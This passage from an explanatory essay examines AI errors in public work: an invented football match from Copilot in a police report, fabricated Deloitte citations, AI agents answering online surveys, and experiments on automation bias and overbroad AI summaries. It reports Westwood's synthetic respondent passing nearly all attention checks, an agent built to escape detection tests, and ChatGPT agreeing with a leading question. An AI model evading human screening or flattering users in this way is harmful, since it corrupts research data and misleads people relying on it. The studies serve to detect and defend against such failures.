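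People whose job was to question the police did no better. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the safety group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence, even though the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told MPs on 1 December that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, although he was still making inquiries. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the intelligence. In terms of the maths teacher's five steps, he had met the facts but hadn't recognised the misfit.

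### "We do not use AI"

MPs asked about AI almost as soon as they learned that the match was invented. On 1 December Guildford denied that an AI search was responsible and blamed "social media scraping", The JC reported. On 6 January he told them instead that the force had looked into the matter and the information came from a Google search. "We do not use AI," he said. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asked whether he meant the AI function on Google, and he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search.

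He had also told the inspectors that the force had used no AI in preparing the report. But the inspectors interviewed 20 people and collected about 200 documents, and another witness from the force told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford said he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January, and he corrected his evidence three days later. The home secretary said on 14 January that she had no confidence in him, and he retired within days.

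The Home Affairs Committee accepted that the head of the force had not meant to mislead it. The search was unauthorised, and those who knew of it had not at first told him. But people inside the force had disclosed it by 6 January, and the MPs thought he had shown "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity" by not finding out. He did not learn how the sentence had been produced until more than five weeks after the MPs' first question.

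A reader who knows where a statement came from knows how to check it. If a note had read "Copilot says Maccabi played West Ham in 2023", somebody might have looked the match up. Once the sentence was in the silver commander's plan, it looked like police intelligence. By the time of the written report, an officer could have found it in an email, a plan and the briefing to the gold group, but all three came from a single search, so none was an independent check. The fake Canadian journalist's earlier bylines had not been independent checks either.

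The inspectorate published its full findings in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it recommended that chief constables introduce quality checks for any intelligence or risk assessment that AI has helped to produce. It also recommended new guidance that members of safety groups should declare any use of AI and have a person verify its output.

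A person who checked a list of results would have caught the West Ham match, and one who went back to the Dutch reports would have caught the story about the river. A rule requiring people to declare AI use is a weaker safeguard, because it relies on the user to disclose it and on everyone who later copies the sentence to keep the label. The force has since banned AI from this kind of intelligence work, but the search of 5 September was already unauthorised, so a ban might not have prevented it.

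AI could also have helped the police check the draft. An officer could have given a current chatbot the draft and the official Dutch reports and asked it to list every sentence in the draft that the reports contradicted or did not support. It would very likely have listed the sentence about the canal, because the systems that Yu and colleagues tested were much better at answering from a document they were given than at finding one. But nobody in charge of the report seems to have wanted such a list.

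The conduct investigation is not finished. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it had served notices of possible gross misconduct on Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member, and notices of possible misconduct on two other officers. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It also alleges that Guildford may have failed to make sure anyone properly examined an influential document. The IOPC stresses that a notice does not mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

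### Asking a second chatbot

After the story broke, journalists at LBC asked ChatGPT about the match. In the prompt Moore quotes, they wrote as if the match had taken place and asked whether it was "one for the ages". ChatGPT agreed that "it definitely felt like one of those nights" and went on to talk about memorable European evenings.

The LBC test was one leading question to one system, so it is weak evidence of how often chatbots invent matches. The intelligence manager presumably asked Copilot something more neutral. The test is more useful as a warning against checking one chatbot's answer with another. An officer who was unsure of Copilot's answer might well have typed it into ChatGPT, and a chatbot can simply agree when the question contains the answer. Even with a better question, agreement between the two would have been weak evidence, because Microsoft built Copilot largely on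 models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A list of West Ham's fixtures would have been a better check because it doesn't depend on either chatbot.

### Government reports with invented references

Two governments that had hired the consulting firm Deloitte also ended up with invented material in official reports, and in both cases someone outside government caught it.

In Australia, Deloitte reviewed a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the review in 2025. It credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer at his university, with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He knew her work well enough to doubt immediately that the book existed. He found more invented references, and the review also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.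 Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and repaid part of its fee.

In the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, the errors were in a Deloitte plan for staffing the health service. Reporters at The Independent, a local news site, checked the plan's references and found that some of the cited papers didn't exist. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher whom the plan named as an author of one of them, confirmed that it didn't exist. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

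Rudge knew the field, Tomblin Murphy knew what she had written, and Mann knew what Maccabi had done in Britain. None of them had been assigned to check the document before the government relied on it, and none needed special access, because anyone can check a reference in a library catalogue. It's much harder to find out whether AI also shaped the argument around the references, for instance by leaving out studies that contradicted it.

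### Errors that nobody looks up

Officials' use of AI is no longer unusual. British departments gave Copilot to thousands of civil servants in a trial in late 2024, and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often consulted chatbots for a second opinion. It is harder to establish how much of what officials and legislators read in briefings now comes from such tools. The West Midlands case is a reason to distrust any count that relies on managers, because in December 2025 the chief constable would have wrongly told a surveyor that his force did not use AI to prepare intelligence.

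Known cases are a poor guide to what else is in those briefings. Suppose that in one year AI puts 100 invented events into official documents and causes 100 important omissions, and that outsiders find 30 of the inventions, because anyone can look them up, but only one of the omissions. A careful person listing the known cases would reasonably conclude that AI's main fault is inventing things. These numbers are made up, but there is little doubt about the direction of the bias. Even the West Midlands affair is known around the world for an invented match that barely mattered to the decision.

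Slow drift in the ratings would be even harder to notice. A police force might rate visiting supporters from 1 to 10, and each year an officer might ask an AI tool to summarise last year's assessment before writing the new one. If each summary kept the incidents but dropped a few of the qualifications, as the rewritten news stories did, the rating might rise by a fifth of a point a year. After ten years, a club's supporters would have gone from 5 to 7 without behaving any differently, and every incident in the file would be real. There would be no made-up match for newspapers to report, and to notice the change somebody would have to compare the ratings with arrests or injuries at the club's matches over the decade.

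Nor can anyone count the undetected errors by waiting for them to surface. There is a standard way to estimate them, which ecologists use to count fish. Two reviewers separately check the same set of briefings. Say the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer has then caught half of the first one's errors. If that is the second reviewer's usual rate, the 15 errors are half of the total, which must be about 30:

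total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers have found 25 different errors, so about five remain. The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find, but that isn't true here. If both reviewers look up references and neither telephones Amsterdam, they will find nearly the same errors, and the formula will estimate that they missed almost none.

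## Online surveys that AI can answer

Reporters checked the West Midlands report by questioning police officers who had been on duty in Amsterdam. A researcher who doubts an official claim about millions of people can't ask them all, so she surveys a sample. Kishore and colleagues did this in Puerto Rico when they could not get the government's death records.

An online survey can check an indicator because the people who answer it can see the facts for themselves. Suppose that after a storm an electricity company reports restoring power to 95 percent of homes, when the true figure is 70 percent. A survey of residents would give a figure near 70, because residents know whether their own power is back. An AI system answering in a resident's place can only guess from published information, which may be little more than the company's announcement. If a fifth of the answers came from such systems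 and matched the announcement, the survey would give 75 percent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95), which would still show that the company's figure was too high. If all the answers did, the survey would give 95 percent and seem to confirm the company's claim.

AI gets into survey data in two ways. Paid respondents can use it to answer without telling the researcher, or the researcher can question a model instead of people.

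### How panels recruit and pay

Most online surveys use panels of people who have agreed to answer questions for money. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, for example by responding to an advertisement on social media. On platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), workers pick from a list of studies and earn perhaps $1.50 for each one. Other companies are marketplaces that provide respondents from many suppliers, so a researcher may know little about how they signed up.

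Researchers screen respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, and discard the answers of those who fail. The better platforms also verify identities and track each account's activity over time.

Survey fraud was common before chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* with its head of survey methods, Courtney Kennedy, describes "bogus respondents" who rush through surveys for the reward and tend to answer "yes". These respondents can badly distort estimates of rare opinions. One online survey suggested that 20 percent of young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. According to CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, the figure was 3 percent when Pew asked a representative sample. If 3 percent is right, a little over a sixth of the online sample answering "yes" to everything would be enough to produce the 20 percent figure.

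### Westwood's synthetic respondent

A synthetic respondent is an AI system that answers a survey in place of a person. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built one to test whether researchers' usual checks would catch it. He gave it a new persona for each run, with an age, income, education level and home state. Its answers were consistent with each other. Personas with higher incomes reported higher rents, and an 88-year-old with three children reported spending no time at children's sports events because hers had grown up.

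Westwood tested an AI respondent on 20 attention checks, 300 times each. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. The respondent ran on o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model far weaker than today's, so a lack of ability is unlikely to keep AI out of surveys now.

The 99.8 percent figure measures performance on the checks, most of which researchers designed to catch bored people and simple scripts. A correct answer no longer shows that a person gave it. Westwood did not test whether the system could join a commercial panel and stay there, which is a separate obstacle.

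He also calculated how many such answers it would take to mislead a poll's readers, using seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. Adding 10 to 52 answers for the trailing candidate would have changed who was ahead. Adding 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

These numbers are small because the polls were close. Imagine a poll of 1,600 people in which 784 choose Adams (49 percent), 768 choose Baker (48 percent) and 48 choose neither. Adams leads by 16 people, so 17 synthetic answers for Baker reverse the result, and they make up only 1 percent of the enlarged sample. If the 17 had split about evenly between the candidates, hardly anything would have changed. In general,

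reported result = (1 − s) × real result + s × synthetic result

where s is the share of answers that are synthetic. Suppose 52 percent of people support a policy and 5 percent of the answers are synthetic. If all the synthetic answers oppose the policy, reported support drops to 49.4 percent and the majority disappears. If they split evenly, it is 51.9 percent. Even splits do much more harm to estimates of rare things. If 2 percent of people have had some unusual illness and half of the synthetic respondents say they have had it, the reported rate is 4.4 percent, more than twice the truth.

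Someone who answers surveys for money has no reason to favour Baker, though a model may be biased. A government or campaign would have a reason, but it would still need accounts that the panel accepted and selected for that survey. Westwood points out that other polls would expose a strange result in a national election, but many subjects have few polls to compare. A researcher checking an official claim usually has little to compare her results with, and hers may be the only survey of a province's power supply that year.

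### Claims that it was already happening

Westwood did not measure how often AI answers surveys, and wrote that nobody had a precise figure. Two later letters to the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), which had published his paper, offered evidence from real data.

Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* that bots might already have entered one of their Prolific datasets, citing odd patterns in response times. Chetverikov reanalysed the data alongside results from a similar offline task and concluded in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual response times do not imply bots and that the concerns were unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and his co-authors accepted that their markers could not establish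 that bots were present. They kept their warning and supported it with videos of bots completing three standard tasks. The videos show that AI can do these tasks, but not how often anyone uses it to do them.

Sean Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied to the same letter with an audit of one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues cite the audit's rate of AI help as 4.4 percent in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). Westwood and Frederick projected that this rate could inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points.

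### The reply by Rothschild and colleagues

Five survey researchers thought that all of this overstated the danger. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood and others conflate three things:

- a person asks a chatbot for help with some answers, usually the open-ended ones;
- a person gives an AI agent the link to a survey, and the agent completes it;
- an agent lives inside a managed panel without human involvement, keeping up an account and taking survey after survey.

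Westwood demonstrated the second, and the audit with Frederick was about the first. Westwood's warning about the whole field depends largely on the third, which is much harder because a platform can compare an account's devices, history and behaviour across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues are right that evidence for one of these is poor evidence for another, and each needs a different defence.

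They also object that Westwood withheld his code, and that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling or analysis. They find no sign that Westwood and Frederick applied existing methods for discouraging chatbot use before counting, so the 4.4 percent may be higher than a careful researcher would see. The objection about the code is the weakest, since publishing it would also have helped people who wanted to cheat.

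Andrew Gordon, one of the five, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. The reply states both facts at the top, and also that PNAS rejected it in May 2026. It does not estimate how much contamination there is.

For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms to estimate how common AI agents are in online surveys. They detected agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses on MTurk and in 1 percent or fewer on every other platform. But the flagged answers on MTurk were so poor that they looked like the work of old-fashioned scripts. Careless and dishonest people were a much bigger problem and were most common on marketplaces.

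Prolific funded that study and built its detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI completed in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. But the 125 came from only five systems, one of them Prolific's own. Westwood, who had declined to take part, objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not released the detector, though readers can't examine the tool he relies on either.

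### Better counts from late 2026

Researchers without ties to Prolific have since produced two better estimates. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 AI-detection tests to 211 people in person. More than 16 percent failed some of the tests, which would have misclassified many humans as AI. The researchers kept the five tests that people rarely failed but AI agents often did. Of the in-person participants, 2.4 percent failed at least one of these five. Across seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific, which was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate, to 41 percent on MTurk.

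A failed test does not prove AI use, because people who paste in an answer they looked up can also fail. That probably explains some of the gap between this 41 percent and the 11 to 16 percent that Gordon and colleagues found. But the flagged answers changed a result, whatever produced them. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did (2.33 against 0.86 on average). Without the flagged answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

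Zhang and colleagues also tried an expanded version of Westwood's instructions. Agents that worked alone with it failed the new tests every time, so Westwood's 99.8 percent figure no longer applies to the best available screening. An expert who knew every test in advance built an agent that escaped detection, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so it could not make money. The expense would matter little to a government, which could buy the 17 answers for Baker for about $106 if it could get the accounts.

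Sehgal and colleagues studied the more common practice of asking a chatbot for help. They got 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their ChatGPT histories and their records of completed studies, then matched the two by time. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1 percent involved AI help, and the share did not rise over time. About two-thirds of the workers had used AI help at least once, and 5 percent of them accounted for 64 percent of the cases.

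| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Westwood and Frederick | Presumed AI help on one platform | 4.4 percent |
| Gordon and colleagues | AI agents on ten platforms | 11 to 16 percent on MTurk, at most 1 percent elsewhere |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed an AI test on seven platforms | 6 to 41 percent |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1 percent |

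The 1 percent figure may miss some AI use, because three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect, and people running fake accounts are unlikely to donate records. Still, it explains why earlier figures were so alarming. Surveys that ask whether people have ever used AI produce a high number even if each person used it in only one of a hundred studies. A widely repeated figure of 45 percent, from a pilot study in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, is the share of participants who tried to copy or paste anything on a page with an open-ended question.

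The evidence suggests that AI answers few surveys on the better platforms and may answer many on the worst ones. Not much prevents this from changing. Researchers paid for 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 that went to studies known to forbid AI. More than half of the assisted submissions included AI-supplied content for a personal question, such as one about an attitude or a preference, to which only the respondent knows the right answer.

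### Asking the model instead

Some companies now sell surveys that no person has answered. They ask a language model to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old Hispanic woman with a college degree, and repeat this for thousands of invented people. Researchers call this silicon sampling. It is cheap, takes minutes, and gives fraudsters no way to corrupt the results.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, ran the best-known early test of whether AI can stand in for survey respondents. They described 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Study in 2016 or 2020 to ChatGPT, 30 times each. ChatGPT then rated groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), as the respondents had. Its average ratings were close to the human ones, but its answers varied less than people's did.

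Its errors were worse when the researchers examined how ratings depended on age, income and other traits. They measured each relationship as a coefficient in a statistical model, such as the change in warmth towards immigrants that goes with more education. 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those, or roughly one in seven overall, had the effect in the wrong direction. The same prompt also gave different results in April and July 2023, because the company had changed the model in between.

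That model is long obsolete, so the tests of the past two years matter more. Verasight, a polling company, has run several such tests with the analyst G. Elliott Morris. In the first, quoted by FlowingData (2025), the models' estimates of approval of President Trump and of voting intentions differed from the human results by 4 to 23 points. The models almost never answered "don't know", although about 3 percent of people did. The average error was about 8 points for the main demographic groups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that moving to GPT-5 and adding data on turnout and attitudes did not reliably help. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points.

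In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a later system that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions the error reached 12.8 points, and neither more data nor bigger models fixed it. Verasight sells surveys of real people and would lose business if silicon samples worked, but academic research has found similar problems. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several studies in which simulated people answered too consistently or failed to reproduce how opinions correlate. In one of them, a statistical formula with no language model did as well as the best simulated respondents. Models do better when researchers train them on survey data or give them long interviews with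 the people they are to imitate, which requires interviewing those people first.

Kennedy says that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. Too little variation is a serious fault in a survey meant to test an official claim, because the evidence that something is wrong often comes from an unusual minority, such as the villages still without power after the company has reconnected everyone else. An average that is accurate to within two points could still leave those villages out.

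### When opinion has just changed

A model can estimate public opinion because people with similar lives have tended to answer in similar ways, and it has learned those patterns from text and survey data. When asked about a 60-year-old nurse in Ohio, it gives roughly the answer that such people used to give. This works until something like a price shock, a scandal or a hurricane changes how people's backgrounds relate to their opinions. If a governor's approval falls from 60 to 45 percent in a month because of a power outage, respondents' jobs, ages and states are the same as before, so the model will still estimate about 60 percent.

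Ordinary accuracy tests barely detect this failure. Suppose a pollster asks the same 20 questions every month, and this month opinion has moved by 15 points on one question and not at all on the others. A model that repeats last month's answers will have an average error of only 0.75 points (15 divided by 20), so it will look more accurate than most polls even though it missed the only change. The test by Bisbee and colleagues has a related weakness, because the surveys from 2016 and 2020 were already public when OpenAI trained the model they tested.

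Current models can search the news, so they can learn about the hurricane. If they find recent polls, they can report those, but then the information comes from somebody else's survey. If they find none, they have to guess how people have reacted, which is hard to deduce from events. When inflation in Argentina slowed in 2013, households still expected high inflation, and economists knew this because someone had surveyed households.

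None of the Verasight tests isolates a sudden change of opinion, so the argument rests partly on inference. The large errors on new questions support it, because a new question and a new event both leave the model with few past answers to use. On stable questions, the case for silicon samples is stronger than their critics acknowledge. A human poll of 500 people has a margin of error of about 4 points, and a model that is off by 2 points would have a smaller error than that.

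### Places that nobody has surveyed

A model also has few past answers to draw on for places that researchers have seldom surveyed. Most tests of silicon sampling use American surveys. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which tries the method in Singapore, found only one earlier simulation study devoted to public opinion there. That study simulated "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" Singaporeans more accurately than others. Singapore is rich and well documented, so the method is likely to do worse in a poor rural province.

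Researchers' choice of subjects may widen the difference. Hao and colleagues analysed tens of millions of papers for a 2026 study in Nature and found that research using AI concentrates on fewer topics, those with plentiful data. AI may not have caused this narrowing, since scientists who already worked with large datasets had the most reason to adopt it. But if such work attracts funding and advances careers, fewer researchers will go to places where they must first collect the data. Those places would then have poor indicators, few researchers to question them, and simulated surveys that nobody could check.

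### What it costs to ask real people

The cheapest remedy is a panel that verifies its members. Gordon and colleagues found that platforms that recruit their own members charge more but cost less per usable answer, because researchers discard fewer answers. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* notes that stricter identity checks raise privacy concerns. An Argentine economist threatened with prosecution in 2011, for example, might not have wanted to criticise official figures on an account linked to her passport. Researchers also have to take the platform's word for much of the checking. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* argues that researchers trust even the most reputable platforms too much, and documents irregularities on Prolific.

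Address-based samples remove most of the opportunity for fraud. Pew picks American home addresses at random and invites people by post, so nobody can volunteer or open a second account. Its panel members take fewer than two surveys a month, for about $11 each. Pew estimates that a member who let AI answer would make about $22 a month, while a fraudster with five bots on opt-in panels might make $30,000. *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) reports that many official and academic surveys have adopted panels that select their members at random.

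Such panels are expensive. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 people, and at $11 each the rewards alone would come to about $56,000. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, a commentary on the website of the radio station AM 920 The Answer, puts the cost of a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people in the tens of thousands of dollars. Pew's response rate was 3 percent after counting everyone who ignored the first letter or later dropped out, and weighting can only partly correct for how the other 97 percent differ. The method also needs a nearly complete list of addresses and a working postal service, which a country may lack after a disaster.

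A face-to-face interviewer can see that a person is answering and whether the home's lights are on. This method is the slowest and usually the most expensive. If an interviewer costs $200 a day, including travel, and interviews six households a day, fieldwork for a survey the size of the one in Puerto Rico (3,299 households) would cost about $110,000. Interviewers sometimes invent interviews, so supervisors have to revisit some homes, and people may be less frank with a stranger at the door than in an online survey.

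A researcher testing an official claim can often manage with far fewer visits, or use a small set of them to correct a model's estimates. The number she needs depends on how wrong the claim is. To be reasonably sure that Adams's 49 to 48 lead over Baker is real, a pollster would have to interview nearly 40,000 people. The electricity company's claim is off by 25 points, so a much smaller sample is enough to test it. If interviewers visited 100 random homes and found the power on in 70, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way, and the company's 95 percent would be far outside it. At the same rates, those visits would cost about $3,400.

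## Experiments on whether people catch an AI tool's mistakes

People don't spend $3,400 checking an electricity company's claim unless they have a reason to doubt it. If they learn of the claim from an AI summary, they have to find that reason in the summary or in what they already know. Researchers have tested a simpler version of this problem by giving people an AI tool that gets certain questions wrong and counting how many notice.

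### Choosing a car with AI search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 workers on Mechanical Turk to imagine running a delivery service in a city. Each worker compared five pairs of SUVs, looking for the one in each pair with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly assigned workers to use either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool that ran on GPT-3.5. They gave everyone the same last question because the AI tool often got it wrong. It tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller.

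| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the first four questions | 92.3 percent | 95.3 percent |
| Correct on the last question | 93 percent | 47 percent |

The difference in accuracy on the first four questions could easily be chance, so when the AI tool was right, it halved the time people took with no clear loss of accuracy.

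Nobody using the AI tool caught its mistake. The 47 percent who chose the right car on the last question were the 24 people, out of 51, who received correct figures. The other 27 received wrong figures, and all of them chose the wrong car. Whether people received correct figures depended on how they asked. Most of those who got a wrong answer to their only query had pasted in the researchers' question, while those who got a right one tended to have reworded it. The 11 people who made at least four queries, enough to look up both measurements for both cars, all got accurate answers. Afterwards, users of the AI tool rated its results as reliable as the other group rated the search engine's.

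The tool also gave the same answer every time it received the same question, so two colleagues who both pasted in the same question could not have caught its mistakes by comparing answers.

In a second experiment, with 120 workers, Spatharioti and colleagues marked doubtful figures in colour. They used an older model, GPT-3, because it provided the probability of each number it generated. One group saw figures with a probability of 50 percent or less in red, another also saw the rest in green, and a third saw plain text. On the question with the mistake, 26 percent of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53 percent of the red-only group and 58 percent of the red-and-green group. The colours worked by getting people to query the tool again. Among people who had asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 in the two colour groups made a useful follow-up query, compared with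 2 of 19 in the plain-text group.

The experiment's setup favoured the colours. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first one on that question, so red appeared where the mistake was and a second query gave the right answer. Outside the laboratory, a low probability means only that the model might well have written a different number. A false number that thousands of articles repeat would probably be coloured green. For example, in the spring of 2018, a model trained on news coverage of Hurricane Maria would probably have assigned a high probability to the false count of 64 deaths.

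Spatharioti and colleagues ran both experiments in 2023 with models that are long obsolete, so we can't use the 47 percent to estimate how often a current tool would mislead a car buyer. People's behaviour seems to have changed less. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who supervised AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They caught far more defects on some tasks than on others, yet felt about equally confident on all of them.

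In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a log of an agent's steps. With a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Colours may have helped more than this display because they pointed to one number, whereas a list of assumptions leaves the reader to work out which is false.

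### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Doctors know their subject and are used to being responsible for mistakes, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers had little reason to care about cargo space. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

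Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with the usual medical resources. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. The other 22 got recommendations without errors. The leading diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time among doctors given the errors, compared with 90.5 percent among the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 10.0 to 26.6).

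These averages cover all six cases, but only three cases included bad advice. If the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points came from those three, the bad advice lowered the doctors' scores on them by about 29 points, to about 62 percent. That is still much better than the car buyers did. But some of the doctors may have avoided the errors by not consulting ChatGPT, since only about 70 percent in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

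The trial can't show whether flawed AI is worse than no AI, because both groups had AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study that compared 223 health professionals' accuracy with and without advice. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been with no advice.

Experience gives some protection against an AI tool's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 percent when the suggestion was correct to 19.8 percent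 when it was wrong, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

Even the experts misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI gave a bad suggestion, although they could see the images themselves. A reporter who gets a wrong figure from a chatbot is usually less able to catch the error, because she has neither a specialist's training nor anything like the mammogram to check the figure against.

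### What people learn from a summary

Experts catch more errors because they know more about the subject, and AI summaries may affect how much of that knowledge people acquire. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web links. Those who used the summaries gained shallower knowledge, even when both groups had the same core facts.

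In one of the experiments, 1,501 other people judged advice that participants had written after their research, without knowing how the participants had done that research. According to the library news site infoDOCKET (2025), these readers found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Yun, who teaches at New Mexico State University, told the university that ordinary search makes people compare sources and put the information together, and that language models "collapse that effort into a single summary". Comparing sources is also how people discover that the sources disagree. Anyone who opened three pages about Argentine inflation in 2010 would probably have seen more than one inflation rate. An AI summary can mention such a disagreement, but if it doesn't, someone who reads only the summary won't see it.

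According to PsyPost, the participants earned the same whether their advice was good or bad, so people with something at stake might learn more from either method. Melumad and Yun did not test whether the people who had used AI were worse at recognising false claims afterwards, though that seems likely given how much experience helped the radiologists.

### Qualifications that disappear

The car buyers and doctors could see the wrong answer, but sometimes a warning sign disappears before anyone can react to it. Researchers often express their warnings as small qualifications, such as how long a trial lasted or which patients took part, and a summary can omit these without including anything that looks false.

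Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They checked whether the summaries made conclusions too broad by applying a result to people in general instead of those in the study, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

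For example, one trial tested the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. The published conclusion was that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses, the length of the trial and the lack of effect on body mass index. A doctor reading the summary would have no reason to ask what happens after 26 weeks.

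Peters and Chin-Yee also counted the opposite mistake, in which a summary was narrower than the original. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts each newer model summarized too broadly and how many too narrowly after a simple request for a summary.

| Model | Summary too broad | Summary too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 |
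| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 |

The Claude models' summaries were not significantly more likely than the abstracts to contain broad conclusions, but most other models' summaries were. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with experts' summaries of the same articles, published in a medical newsletter. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

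The criteria were strict enough that a model counted as overgeneralising if it changed "did not" to "does not" in a result about coffee and irregular heartbeats. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. Experts wrote the newsletter for other experts, so a university press office might well have done worse. Still, nearly all the changes went in the same direction, which carelessness alone would not produce.

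Nobody seems to have repeated this test with the models of late 2026, but there is some related evidence. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. An AI tool blocked by a journal's paywall may therefore start from an overconfident version of the findings. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret broad scientific claims, and acknowledges that a broad reading is sometimes appropriate. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its reading by citing related findings, which a single paper's abstract would leave out.

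Official statistics carry similar qualifications, which a summary can drop just as the rewritten news stories did.

### Fewer mistakes and less checking

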